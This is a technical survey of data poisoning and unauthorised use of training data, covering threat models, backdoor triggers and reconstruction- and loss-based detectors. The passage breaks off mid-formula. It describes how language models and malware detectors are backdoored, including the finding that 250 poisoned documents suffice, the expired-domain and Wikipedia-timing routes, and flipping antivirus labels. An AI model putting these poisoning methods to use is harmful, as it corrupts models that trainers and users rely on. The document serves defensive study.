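# Data Poisoning and Unauthorised Use of Training Data: Threat Models and Detection by Reconstruction

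## The training pipeline, the two kinds of harm, and what a victim sample is

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training records so that the finished machine-learning model behaves badly. Unauthorised use of training data occurs when a model's maker trains it on somebody else's records without permission. Detectors exist for both, and some use reconstruction. They hide part of a record, have a model predict it from the rest, and measure the error.

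Reconstruction can also catch damaged inputs after a model is deployed. *Picket* (Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas, 2020) presents such a detector for tabular data (data in rows and columns) and defines the term "victim sample" for the inputs it looks for. Picket also cleans training data, but it does not address unauthorised use, which needs other tests.

### From collection to inference

A classifier is the simplest model to picture. It takes a record and returns one label from a fixed list. Liu and colleagues tested Picket on tables including one of 32,561 US Census records of adults. Each record has fourteen attributes, and the label is whether the person makes more than $50,000 a year.

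To build such a classifier, the trainer (the person or organisation that trains the model) first collects records from surveys, customers, sensors or the web. Somebody then labels each record with the right answer. The census records already contain the answers, but an analyst or another program has to decide which suspicious computer files are malware. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions closely fit the labels. The trainer tests the model on records held back from training (a fifth of each table, in Picket's case), then deploys it so that users or other programs can send it new, unlabelled records. Answering these queries is called inference.

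Published accounts divide the pipeline differently. *Landseer* (2026) has four stages and does not name labelling as one of them, whereas *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists nineteen steps and separates labelling from collection. The finer division is useful for security because different people may supply a record and label it, and an attacker may control only one of them. The nineteen steps also include retraining on fresh data, so records can keep entering the pipeline long after the first deployment.

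### Who harms whom

In poisoning, a contributor of data harms the trainer. Security companies are an obvious target. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) cites an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day. That is far too many for analysts to read, so the companies collect samples automatically, extract features from them and retrain their detection models on those features. Anyone who can get a file into that stream can contribute to the training set. An attacker can submit files crafted to make later versions of the model make errors, harming the company and its customers.

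Some people attempt this openly. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) described online groups that plant false text for AI companies to collect. The groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This is weak evidence of training-data poisoning, because a search summary can repeat a web page that the system has just fetched, with no training involved.

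In unauthorised use, the trainer harms the data owner, the person or organisation with rights over the records. Thomson Reuters sued the legal-research company Ross Intelligence in 2020, accusing it of copying thousands of headnotes (short summaries of points of law) from the Westlaw service to train a competing search engine. A US appeals court ruled for Thomson Reuters in September 2026, with its reasoning under seal, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). In November, Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that US courts had still not settled whether AI firms may train on copyrighted work.

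Ross argued that its training was fair use, so the appeal was about permission. Many owners cannot even tell whether a trainer used their data. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of methods for auditing models, give the example of Clearview AI, which gathered over 3 billion images from public sources and built a face-recognition system that could identify people without their knowledge or consent.

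The two literatures use the word "attacker" for different parties. In research on poisoning, it means the person who tampers with the data. In research on unauthorised use, Du and colleagues call the trainer the adversary, and *VICTOR* (2025), a method for auditing video-recognition models, treats the unauthorised trainer as the attacker. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by calling the dataset's owner the accuser and the model's owner the responder. A trusted arbiter checks the accusation by sending the model prompts.

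Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, classify threats by their direction between data and model. Poisoning runs from data to model, and membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in a model's training data, runs from model to data. They count membership inference as an attack because an outsider could use it to learn that a particular patient's record was in a hospital's dataset. A data owner can run the same test to gather evidence against a trainer. Whether the test is an attack or an audit depends on whether the person running it has a right to the information.

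### Three jobs for a detector

A reconstruction-based detector may perform any of three tasks, and a good result on one is no evidence of how well it performs on the others.

| Job | Who runs the detector | What it examines | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The trainer | Records collected for training | Leave this record out |
| Flagging inputs at inference | Whoever operates the model | One incoming query | Do not rely on this prediction |
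| Testing a suspect model | The data owner | Another party's finished model | The trainer probably used the data |

Picket uses the same reconstruction model to filter training data and to flag inputs at inference. The filter removes poisoned samples, which are training records that an attacker has added or altered, and the detector flags victim samples. Xie, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models*, test suspect models.

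### What a victim sample is

Let *f* be a trained classifier and *x* an input that arrives at inference. Write *x\** for the clean version of the same input and *y* for its correct label; if nothing has corrupted the input, then *x* = *x\**. Liu and colleagues define *x* as a victim sample when

*f*(*x\**) = *y* but *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*.

In words, the model would have got the clean input right, and it gets the corrupted one wrong because of the corruption.

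Their illustration shows red circles and blue stars on a plane. A line through the plane, called the decision boundary, marks where the classifier's prediction changes from one class to the other. The argument uses four points, whose positions here are invented to make it easier to follow. Suppose the classifier uses only a point's horizontal position, and predicts "star" above 5 and "circle" otherwise.

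- Point A is a circle at 6. It is clean, and the classifier wrongly predicts "star".
- Point B is a star at 4. It is clean too, and the classifier wrongly predicts "circle".
- Point C is a star that belongs at 12. Corruption has moved it to 7, and the classifier still predicts "star", correctly.
- Point D is a star that belongs at 6. Corruption has moved it to 4, across the boundary, and the classifier now predicts "circle".

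Only D is a victim sample. The errors on A and B reflect the limits of the classifier, and Liu and colleagues leave such errors to ordinary analysis of the model. C has moved more than twice as far as D, but the corruption does not change the classifier's answer. A detector that measured only the amount of corruption would flag C before D.

Whether an input is a victim sample depends on the classifier as well as the input. If the boundary moves to 3, D, still at 4, is no longer a victim sample, because the prediction is "star" again. A detector therefore needs information about the model it protects as well as about what normal data look like. At inference the defender has *x* but neither *x\** nor *y*, so the detector must also work without the two quantities that would show whether *x* is a victim sample.

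Liu and colleagues restate the task as detecting whether *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x\**), which is slightly looser than their definition. Corruption could push point A back across the boundary, and the model would label it correctly by luck. The prediction would then have changed, but A would not be a victim sample, because the model misclassified the clean version.

The definition of a victim sample does not require an attacker. Liu and colleagues consider random noise, systematic noise (errors that depend on the values in the data and so repeat) and adversarial noise, which somebody designs to mislead the model. Their experiments include common spreadsheet errors, such as a missing value that appears as 99999, a number ten times too large after a change of units, and a typing error in a category. Any of these can produce a victim sample. The adversarial case corresponds to what *Adversarial Machine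 Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, calls evasion, in which the attacker alters an input to a trained model rather than its training data.

Other papers use "victim" differently. In *Sampling Attacks* (2020), a paper on membership inference, the "victim model" is the model under attack. In *Dataset Inference* (2021), the victim is a party who wants to know whether someone else's model learned from their private training data. Xie and colleagues use the word for a party whose model has been stolen. In this report, a victim sample is always an input of the kind Liu and colleagues defined. An owner's sample is a record whose owner suspects that a trainer used it.

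### Reconstruction loss

One row of an invented table about workers has three values: age 41, sixteen years of schooling, and forty hours of work a week. We hide the age and have a model trained on many such rows predict it from the other two values. Then we restore the age, hide the schooling, and repeat the process for each remaining value in the row.

| | Age | Years of schooling | Hours a week |
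|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded value | 41 | 16 | 40 |
| Prediction from the other two | 38 | 15 | 43 |
| Squared error | 9 | 1 | 9 |

The errors in the last line are the reconstruction losses of the three values. Now suppose someone typed 400 hours. The prediction for that cell is still 43, since it depends only on age and schooling, but the squared error rises from 9 to 127,449. The losses for age and schooling may rise too, because both predictions now depend on a nonsensical number of hours.

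For a numerical attribute, Picket uses this squared difference as the loss. For a category or a short text, the model assigns probabilities to the true value and several alternatives, and the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the true value. The loss is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 3 when *p* is 0.05. This training is self-supervised, meaning that the hidden value serves as the answer and nobody has to label records as clean or corrupt.

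A large loss means that a value fits badly with the rest of its row. The value may be wrong, or the person may be unusual, and the loss alone does not show which. A small loss does not guarantee that a value is genuine, because someone who changes age, schooling and hours together, so that they remain consistent, can keep all three losses small. Liu and colleagues found that poisoned records tend to have unusually low losses early in training.

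Reconstruction error has a different meaning in a test for unauthorised use. Picket's reconstruction model belongs to the defender and learns what normal data look like. Xie and colleagues instead measure how hard it is to reconstruct hidden information from the outputs of the suspect's model, and they found this easier for data the model had trained on. In their test, easy reconstruction is a sign of prior use but doesn't show whether the record is correct.

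Vassilev and colleagues define "data reconstruction" as an attack that recovers sensitive training data from aggregate information. In detection by reconstruction, the detector hides a value it already has and then predicts it, so it recovers nothing secret.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are victim samples and 900 are good. A detector flags 80 of the victim samples and 45 of the good inputs, 125 in total.

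The true positive rate is the share of bad items that the detector flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. (Another name for it is recall.) The false positive rate is the share of good items that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are bad, 80 out of 125, or 64%. The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71.

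F1 reaches 1 only when the detector catches every bad item and flags no good one.

Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common the bad items are. If the same detector, with the same two rates, receives 10,000 inputs of which 100 are victim samples, it still catches 80 of them but also raises 495 false alarms (5% of the 9,900 good inputs). Precision drops to about 14% and F1 to about 0.24.

On a test set that is half victim samples, a detector that flags every input has precision 0.5 and recall 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667 without any skill. In several of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a simple comparison method based on the classifier's confidence gets an F1 of exactly 0.6667. Their test sets were therefore probably balanced, and the sensible baseline for their F1 scores is 0.667 rather than zero. They also compute F1 using only victim samples and correctly classified inputs, which leaves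 out clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong, like A and B, although a deployed detector will encounter those too.

Most flags come from comparing a score with a threshold, and moving the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms. A defender can set the threshold using clean reference samples, a small set of trusted records, so that the detector flags, say, no more than 5% of them. To judge the score without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad item scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Liu and colleagues report AUROC for Picket's filter and F1 for its victim-sample detector, and the two sets of figures are not comparable.

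Tests of a suspect model usually produce a single verdict about the model, so their errors also have different consequences. If Picket's filter gives a false positive, the trainer loses one good record, but if a test for unauthorised use does, an innocent trainer is accused of taking someone's data.

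## Setting out the poisoning attacker: aims, knowledge and access

Before choosing a detector, a defender needs a threat model, which is a written set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A filter for suspicious training records may stop a stranger who tries to poison a model by uploading a few mislabelled pictures. The same filter does nothing against a contractor who poisons a model while training it for a client, because the contractor never has to show the client the actual training data.

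### Writing the threat model

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers on poisoning, mostly about image classifiers, and sorts the attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

To describe the attacker's goal, the defender specifies the kind of harm intended. An attack on availability makes the model useless to its ordinary users. An attack on integrity leaves normal service intact and produces errors only where the attacker wants them. An attacker might also seek private information, but Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack with that aim. The defender also specifies whether the attacker wants errors on any input or only on particular ones, and whether the attacker needs a specific wrong label or would accept any wrong label.

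The attacker may know the training data, the model, and the inputs they want misclassified later. Cinà and colleagues listed those inputs separately because some published attacks depend on knowing them, which earlier work had not spelled out. A white-box attacker knows everything, which is rare in practice but gives the defender a worst case to test against. Black-box attackers cannot see inside the model, so most of them train a substitute on similar data, design the attack against the substitute, and rely on it also working against the real model.

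Capability covers what the attacker can alter (labels, the records themselves, or both) and what share of the training set they control. Cinà and colleagues call anything up to 10% a small share, but that is far larger than the shares considered in recent work on language models. Capability also depends on who trains the model and how. Some developers train from scratch on collected data, some fine-tune a downloaded model (train it further on a smaller dataset), and some pay a third party to do all the training. A malicious third party can change the training procedure as well as the data. It gains little from lowering overall accuracy, though, because the developer would notice when testing the delivered model.

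Newer schemes keep these headings and pay more attention to where the poison enters. NIST (2025) classifies attacks by life-cycle stage as well as by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, its taxonomy also covers supply-chain attacks, according to an OECD summary. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that large language models offer several points of entry. An attacker might gain access to the huge text collections used for pre-training, the example answers used for fine-tuning, or the judgements used later to align the model with people's preferences.

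Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, identified several weak points in a typical pipeline: the websites that distribute datasets and ready-made models, the snapshots that Wikipedia periodically publishes, and the code for the loss function (the error that training minimises). Someone who tampers with that code can bias the model without poisoning any samples, so inspecting the training data would not reveal the attack.

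*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from an Israeli security institute, lists possible attackers, from states and criminal groups to activists who doctor their own work to protect it. An insider can reach labels and training pipelines directly, whereas an attacker with few resources is mostly limited to open data.

Companies that train malware detectors often take their labels from antivirus engines, frequently through VirusTotal, a service that checks a file with more than 70 of them. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker can make small changes to a file that reverse the antivirus verdict but barely change the features a machine-learning detector uses. A detector trained on enough of these files also misclassifies the unaltered original.

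| Part of the threat model | Entry for the antivirus-label attack |
|---|---|
| Goal | Misclassification of chosen files: malware passes as harmless, or harmless software looks malicious |
| Knowledge | The antivirus verdict on any submitted file, and nothing about the detector, its features or its other training data |
| What the attacker changes | The contents of submitted files; the antivirus engines then supply the wrong labels |
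| Share of the data | 5 to 100 poisoned samples for each chosen file |
| Stage | Collection and labelling, before the trainer has the data |
| Constraint | Accuracy on other files must stay normal, so that testing gives no warning |

This attacker is worrying because it does not need to know or guess which features a malware detector uses. Many earlier attacks required this, and commercial developers keep those features secret.

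### The kinds of poisoning

In an indiscriminate attack, or attack on overall accuracy, the attacker tries to make the model wrong on as many ordinary inputs as possible. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a street-sign classifier in which poisoned samples rotate the decision boundary until stop signs fall on the speed-limit side. The simplest method is to mislabel records, though mislabelling records at random can do far less damage than selecting them carefully.

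Poisoning can cause large errors. Hershkovitz describes a 2018 experiment on models that recommend doses of warfarin, a blood thinner with a narrow safe range. Poisoning changed the dose for 75% of patients, by 93.49% on average. A trainer should notice errors of that size in testing if the test records are clean. But if the trainer holds back a fifth of a poisoned table for testing, some of the reference answers will be wrong too.

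A targeted attack makes the model fail on one or a few chosen inputs without disrupting its performance on the rest, so measuring overall accuracy is unlikely to reveal it. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the eight detectors averaged an F1 score of 97.43% on clean test files before poisoning, and between 97.28% and 97.37% afterwards.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when an input carries the attacker's trigger. Esfandiari and colleagues imagine an attacker who adds a small magenta square to some training images and labels them all "airliner". The trained model then classifies a military jet as an airliner whenever the square is in the picture. Cinà and colleagues describe much less conspicuous triggers, including patterns blended into a whole image and ordinary objects such as sunglasses on a face. Unlike the other attackers, this one has to act again after deployment,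 by getting the trigger into an input, so the threat model should state who could do that.

Some attackers cannot change the labels, perhaps because experts check them. They can still alter the records slightly enough that each label still looks correct, which researchers call clean-label poisoning. The term describes a limit on what the attacker can change, and such attacks can serve any of the three aims. Cinà and colleagues list clean-label attacks that reduce overall accuracy, that target chosen inputs, and that plant backdoors. Relabelling the data does not help against these attacks, because the labels are already correct.

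The antivirus attack does not fit this division neatly. The attacker edits only the files, as in a clean-label attack, but the edits cause the labeller to assign wrong labels. Cinà and colleagues mention automated labelling as one of the checks that may force an attacker to keep labels correct, but this attack exploits it.

### Which kinds create victim samples

For a victim sample, *f*(*x\**) = *y* but *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*. In a poisoning case, *f* is the model the trainer deployed after training on the poisoned data.

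If nobody alters the query, then *x* = *x\**, so *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x\**), and the model cannot be right about one and wrong about the other. Attacks on overall accuracy and attacks on a chosen input leave the query unaltered, so neither creates a victim sample. Even a poisoned classifier that mistakes every stop sign for a speed limit sign produces no victim samples if the images are clean.

The poisoning caused the errors by changing the model. To express this harm in symbols, we would need a second model *f*₀, trained without the poison, with *f*₀(*x*) = *y* and *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*. Liu and colleagues' definition cannot express it because it compares two versions of an input under one model.

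A triggered input does fit. Let *x\** be an ordinary photograph of a stop sign and *x* the same photograph with the trigger added. If the backdoor is successful, the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so *f*(*x\**) = "stop". With the trigger, *f*(*x*) is whatever wrong label the attacker chose, say "speed limit".

| Poisoning | Input at inference | Victim sample? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on overall accuracy | Unaltered, *x* = *x\** | No |
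| Attack on one chosen input | Unaltered, *x* = *x\** | No |
| Backdoor, trigger absent | Unaltered, *x* = *x\** | No |
| Backdoor, trigger added | Altered, *x* ≠ *x\** | Yes, if the model classifies *x\** correctly and *x* wrongly |
| Correct labels, aimed at overall accuracy or a chosen input | Unaltered, *x* = *x\** | No |
| Correct labels, used to plant a backdoor, trigger added | Altered, *x* ≠ *x\** | Yes, on the same condition |

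The condition excludes triggered inputs where the trigger fails, because there is no error. It also excludes pictures that already showed a speed-limit sign, because the attacker's label is correct, and pictures that the model misread even without the trigger, because the trigger did not cause the error.

A detector of victim samples can therefore catch at most one product of poisoning, the triggered input. It cannot catch the antivirus attack, because the targeted file is unmodified and contains no trigger. One of Yang and colleagues' targets was WannaCry, a well-known piece of malware, and at the highest level of poisoning all eight malware detectors classified it as harmless. A trainer has to stop this attack earlier, by examining the labels and the training records.

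Poisoning can change which corrupted inputs are victim samples by moving the decision boundary. In the earlier illustration, the classifier predicts "star" above 5. Corruption moved star C from 12 to 7 and star D from 6 to 4, so only D was a victim sample. If poisoned data shift the boundary to 8, the model still classifies C correctly at 12 but gets it wrong at 7, so C becomes a victim sample. D stops being one because the model now misclassifies it even at 6, before corruption. Neither star would be a victim sample without the corruption, which is separate from the poisoning.

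The other complication is that triggers can occur naturally. The clean version is obvious if an attacker edits sunglasses into a photograph, but if the person was actually wearing them, the photograph is accurate and it is hard to say what *x\** would be. On a strict reading, *x* = *x\** and there is no victim sample, although the backdoor works just as well. A detector that looks for corrupted values might miss such an input because none of its values is wrong.

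### How much poison an attacker needs

Large language models read so much text that they would be hard to poison if attackers had to supply a fixed percentage of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers do in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. These documents were meant to plant a simple backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Half of the models read about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the larger ones among them saw far more clean text. The other half were models of the two smallest sizes, which read about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter.

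The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. This was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens, and about 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on 260 billion, a difference of more than a factor of 20.

The number of documents needed was "near-constant", but the strength of the effect varied between models. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the text's perplexity (roughly, how improbable the text is) and counted a rise above 50 as a success. In Anthropic's published charts, 250 documents produced a final rise of about 240 in the smallest model and at least 400 in the others. With 500 documents, the final rises were much closer together across the four model sizes.

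The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

These results have clear limits. It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found more harmful behaviours, such as inserting vulnerabilities into code, harder to achieve. The team did not test models above 13 billion parameters, or whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the safety training that a commercial model goes through afterwards. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

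The study also doesn't show that an attacker could get 250 documents into a real training set. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle for attackers, since someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could always make the page longer. Other evidence suggests that getting material in is not very hard. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia by timing edits around its published copies. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for training language models, and well over a thousand times the share that sufficed for the 13-billion-parameter model. Hershkovitz reports that the same line of research found a way to control 0.01% of some web datasets for about $60, by buying expired web addresses that the datasets still pointed to. Trainers may filter out some of this material, so these figures are closer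 to upper limits than forecasts.

Attackers can reach a malware detector's training data through a public upload form. VirusTotal accepts files from anyone, and subscribers can download files and verdicts to build training sets. Yang and colleagues simulated the labelling service with 13 antivirus engines and put the poisoned samples into the training data themselves. Their targets were 60 files, half malware and half harmless. With 100 poisoned samples per target, the detectors misclassified the targets 92.08% of the time on average. With five per target, the rate was 56.25%.

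The 0.06% of the training set that Yang and colleagues give as the amount of poison is for one target; for all 60, it was 3.711%. Six existing defences, most of which discard the most suspicious-looking records, lowered the attack's success rate only to 82–87%.

In a smaller test on VirusTotal itself, modifying 30 harmless files raised the average number of engines calling them malicious from zero to 25.90. Dataset builders commonly treat about ten detections as enough for a "malware" label, so an attacker could plausibly teach detectors to block a competitor's software. Modifying 30 pieces of malware cut their average detections from 52.40 to 29.43, which is still far too many for a "harmless" label. Teaching a detector to ignore malware this way worked in the simulation, but Yang and colleagues have not shown it on the real service.

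### When clean data strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues found that clean data did little to dilute poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make poison more effective. They told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary number lists, written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. A model fine-tuned on the combined data answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

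More training does not explain this. When the model trained on only the 5,000 poisoned examples for the same number of steps, it still produced no German. Using twenty times as many poisoned examples raised German output to at most 4.0%. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues explain it as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always occur together, so training has no way to tell which of them goes with the German-speaking source, and by default it credits the task. Clean examples show the same task without the name and without any link to German, which leaves the name as the explanation. They put the idea into a simple regression model, where the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

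*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀)).

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is about 0.03 with no clean examples and about 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching ones. With 100 poisoned examples, *L* cannot exceed about 0.06, however much clean data the trainer adds.

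The formula matches the general pattern of the results, but not every result. It limits *L* to about 0.03 when there is no clean data, yet another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, reached 74.0% in one run on 100,000 poisoned examples alone.

The effect also occurs outside language models and without signals hidden in numbers. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The classifier then classified almost all new patched images of 0 to 4 as 7, but only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which the attacker had never poisoned. How far the backdoor spread to these other digits depended on which clean images the researchers added to the training data. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of 0 to 4 raised the figure to 60.5%, while adding the same number of clean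 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered it to 6.2%.

A threat model therefore needs to cover the rest of the dataset, which the trainer supplies, as well as the attacker's share, because the damage depends on both. A trainer who tests a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a model on it alone may see nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with similar clean data.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues always included equal numbers of poisoned requests and harmful requests that had no trigger and were refused. Their data therefore already contained the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add, which may be why further clean data made so little difference. Clarke and colleagues used small models and poisoned data they had made themselves, and did not test pre-training, so it is unknown how often the effect would arise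 in a commercial model.

### Incidents and demonstrations

Only two of the four "real-world" poisoning cases that Hershkovitz presents involved real adversaries. The other two, the warfarin study and the work on Wikipedia copies and expired addresses, were research demonstrations.

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users sent it racist and inflammatory messages, and within 16 hours and about 96,000 tweets it was posting tweets that denied the Holocaust. Microsoft shut it down and said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability. The company never described the vulnerability, so outsiders cannot tell how far the messages changed the underlying model.

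The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is a more deliberate operation. Investigators found more than 1,900 links to its sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, including 922 in the Russian edition and 580 in the Ukrainian. Hershkovitz concludes that the network has successfully poisoned AI training data, citing as evidence that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot offered no warning when people asked about its content. As with the false DuckDuckGo summary, the chatbots may simply have looked up the pages, so the effect of these links on training is not well documented.

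Cinà and colleagues also cite extremists who uploaded pictures of portable ovens labelled as "Jewish baby strollers", which then appeared in Google's image search. The mislabelling was deliberate, but a search engine can return a mislabelled picture without having trained on it.

These cases are probably on record because they were all visible to the public. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until someone uses the trigger, and a company that finds a backdoor has little reason to announce it. The shortage of documented backdoor incidents is therefore weak evidence that nobody has planted any.

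## What the defender can observe, and which detectors that allows

A defender can only use a detector if they can make the measurements it needs. A trainer has every training record and can train on them as often as the budget allows. A company that downloads a finished model has its parameters and can inspect its internal activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next), but it rarely gets the training data. A customer of an online service can send inputs and see the outputs.

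*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on backdoors in speech models, calls defences for these positions white-box, gray-box and black-box. Papers on attacks use the same words for what the attacker knows, which is confusing because a white-box attacker may well face a black-box defender.

A defender who can observe more can also run detectors designed for defenders who observe less. But even the defender who can observe the most sees neither the clean version of a corrupted input nor the model that unpoisoned data would have produced, so every detector relies on indirect evidence.

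### The training set and control of training

A trainer can fit a model to the suspicious data and measure each example's loss after every pass, its representation inside the network, and its effect on other predictions. The trainer doesn't know whether the data contain any poison, how much there is, or which trigger and label the attacker chose. To compensate, many detectors use clean reference samples or a guess at the share of poison.

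Spectral signatures, a 2018 method, requires the guess. Gao, Peng and colleagues trace its lineage in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025). The trainer takes all the records with one label and collects their representations from the trained network. If an attacker has added pictures containing a trigger to that class, the representations form two groups, one for the genuine records and one for the poisoned ones. The trainer finds the direction in which the class varies most, scores each record by its distance from the class average along that direction, and removes the records with the highest scores.

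Poisoned samples are harder to detect this way when they are scarce. If they make up a share *ε* of the class, and the averages of the poisoned and clean samples lie a distance *Δ* apart, the gap adds *ε*(1 − *ε*)*Δ*² to the variance in that direction. This is 0.09*Δ*² at 10% poison but about 0.005*Δ*² at 0.5%, which ordinary differences between pictures can easily hide. The trainer also has to decide how many records to remove without knowing how many are poisoned. A later attack defeated spectral signatures and three related detectors by adding correctly labelled pictures that also carried the trigger, so that the two groups overlapped.

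Gao and colleagues' own detector, Telltale, follows each record's loss throughout training instead of examining the finished model once. It works as follows.

1. Train a model in the usual way and note every record's loss after each pass through the data. Keep only the part after the model has stopped improving on held-out records. In one 120-pass run, this left the losses from the 93rd pass onwards.
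2. Compress each series of losses with a small neural network to remove noise.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes the series by the frequencies of its ups and downs.
4. Group similar records with a clustering algorithm that does not need to know the number of groups in advance. Clean data should form a single group.

The Fourier transform is essential. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, leaving it out cut the true positive rate to 83.30% and raised the false positive rate to 40.10%. With all the steps included, Telltale caught between 97.20% and 99.90% of poisoned samples across four kinds of trigger and flagged at most 0.23% of the clean images.

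Most datasets are not poisoned, so Gao and colleagues also ran the detectors on clean CIFAR-10. Telltale wrongly flagged 1.24% of the images (about 620). ASSET, a rival method, flagged 37.02%, even though it had clean reference samples to work with.

These rates are less reassuring when poison is very rare. Narcissus, a backdoor attack that leaves labels correct, needed to poison only 0.05% of the training set, or 25 images. Telltale found about 96% of them with a false positive rate of 0.61%. It therefore flagged about 24 poisoned images and 305 clean ones, a precision of roughly 7%. A trainer can discard 305 images out of 50,000 without much harm. But a data seller trying to identify dishonest contributors, which is closer to the situation Gao and colleagues have in mind, could not treat a flag as proof of dishonesty.

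Telltale also caught 95.33% of the poison from the attack that had defeated spectral signatures, with a false positive rate of 1.97%. This is encouraging, but that attack's designers were trying to hide differences in representations. An attacker who knew about Telltale would instead try to make the loss curves of poisoned examples match those of clean ones, which this test doesn't cover.

#### Is poison easier to learn?

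A trigger is usually a simpler clue than the real content of a picture, so a model often learns poisoned samples first and gives them a low loss. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) uses this to build HARVEY, which trains a model to be as backdoored as possible and then uses that model to find the poisoned samples.

HARVEY first trains a model briefly on the whole dataset and takes the half with the lowest loss, which should contain most of the poison. It then trains a new reference model on records from that half and makes it unlearn the others. Repeating this over several rounds produces a model that has learned the backdoor and little else. The loss used for sorting is *C*(1 − *p*), where *C* is a constant and *p* is the probability the reference model gives to the record's label. HARVEY sets the threshold at *C*/2, so a record counts as poisoned if *p* is above one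 half. An earlier reference model, which can still do some of the ordinary task, helps to avoid discarding clean images of the attacker's target class. The trainer then trains the final model on the remaining records.

Across six attacks, HARVEY kept the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label) below 2% without any clean reference samples. However, most of those attacks poisoned 10% of the data, and Gao and colleagues found cases in which the underlying assumption fails. When a backdoor worked only on images from one source class, losses were often higher on poisoned samples than on clean ones. With Narcissus, which is not among HARVEY's six attacks, they were always higher. Picket's filter depends on a related pattern in reconstruction losses, so the same doubt applies to it.

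#### Starting from a few confirmed cases

Sometimes a trainer has found some of the poison, perhaps while investigating a model that misbehaved. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this helps. Its standard setting on CIFAR-10 uses only 22 verified images, of which 20 are clean (two from each of the ten classes) and two have been confirmed as poisoned by an expert.

Training a classifier on 22 images would be hopeless. SAGE instead trains a network on a separate image collection to place similar pictures close together, then freezes it. Each unverified image *x* gets a score that is a weighted average over the verified images *x*ⱼ:

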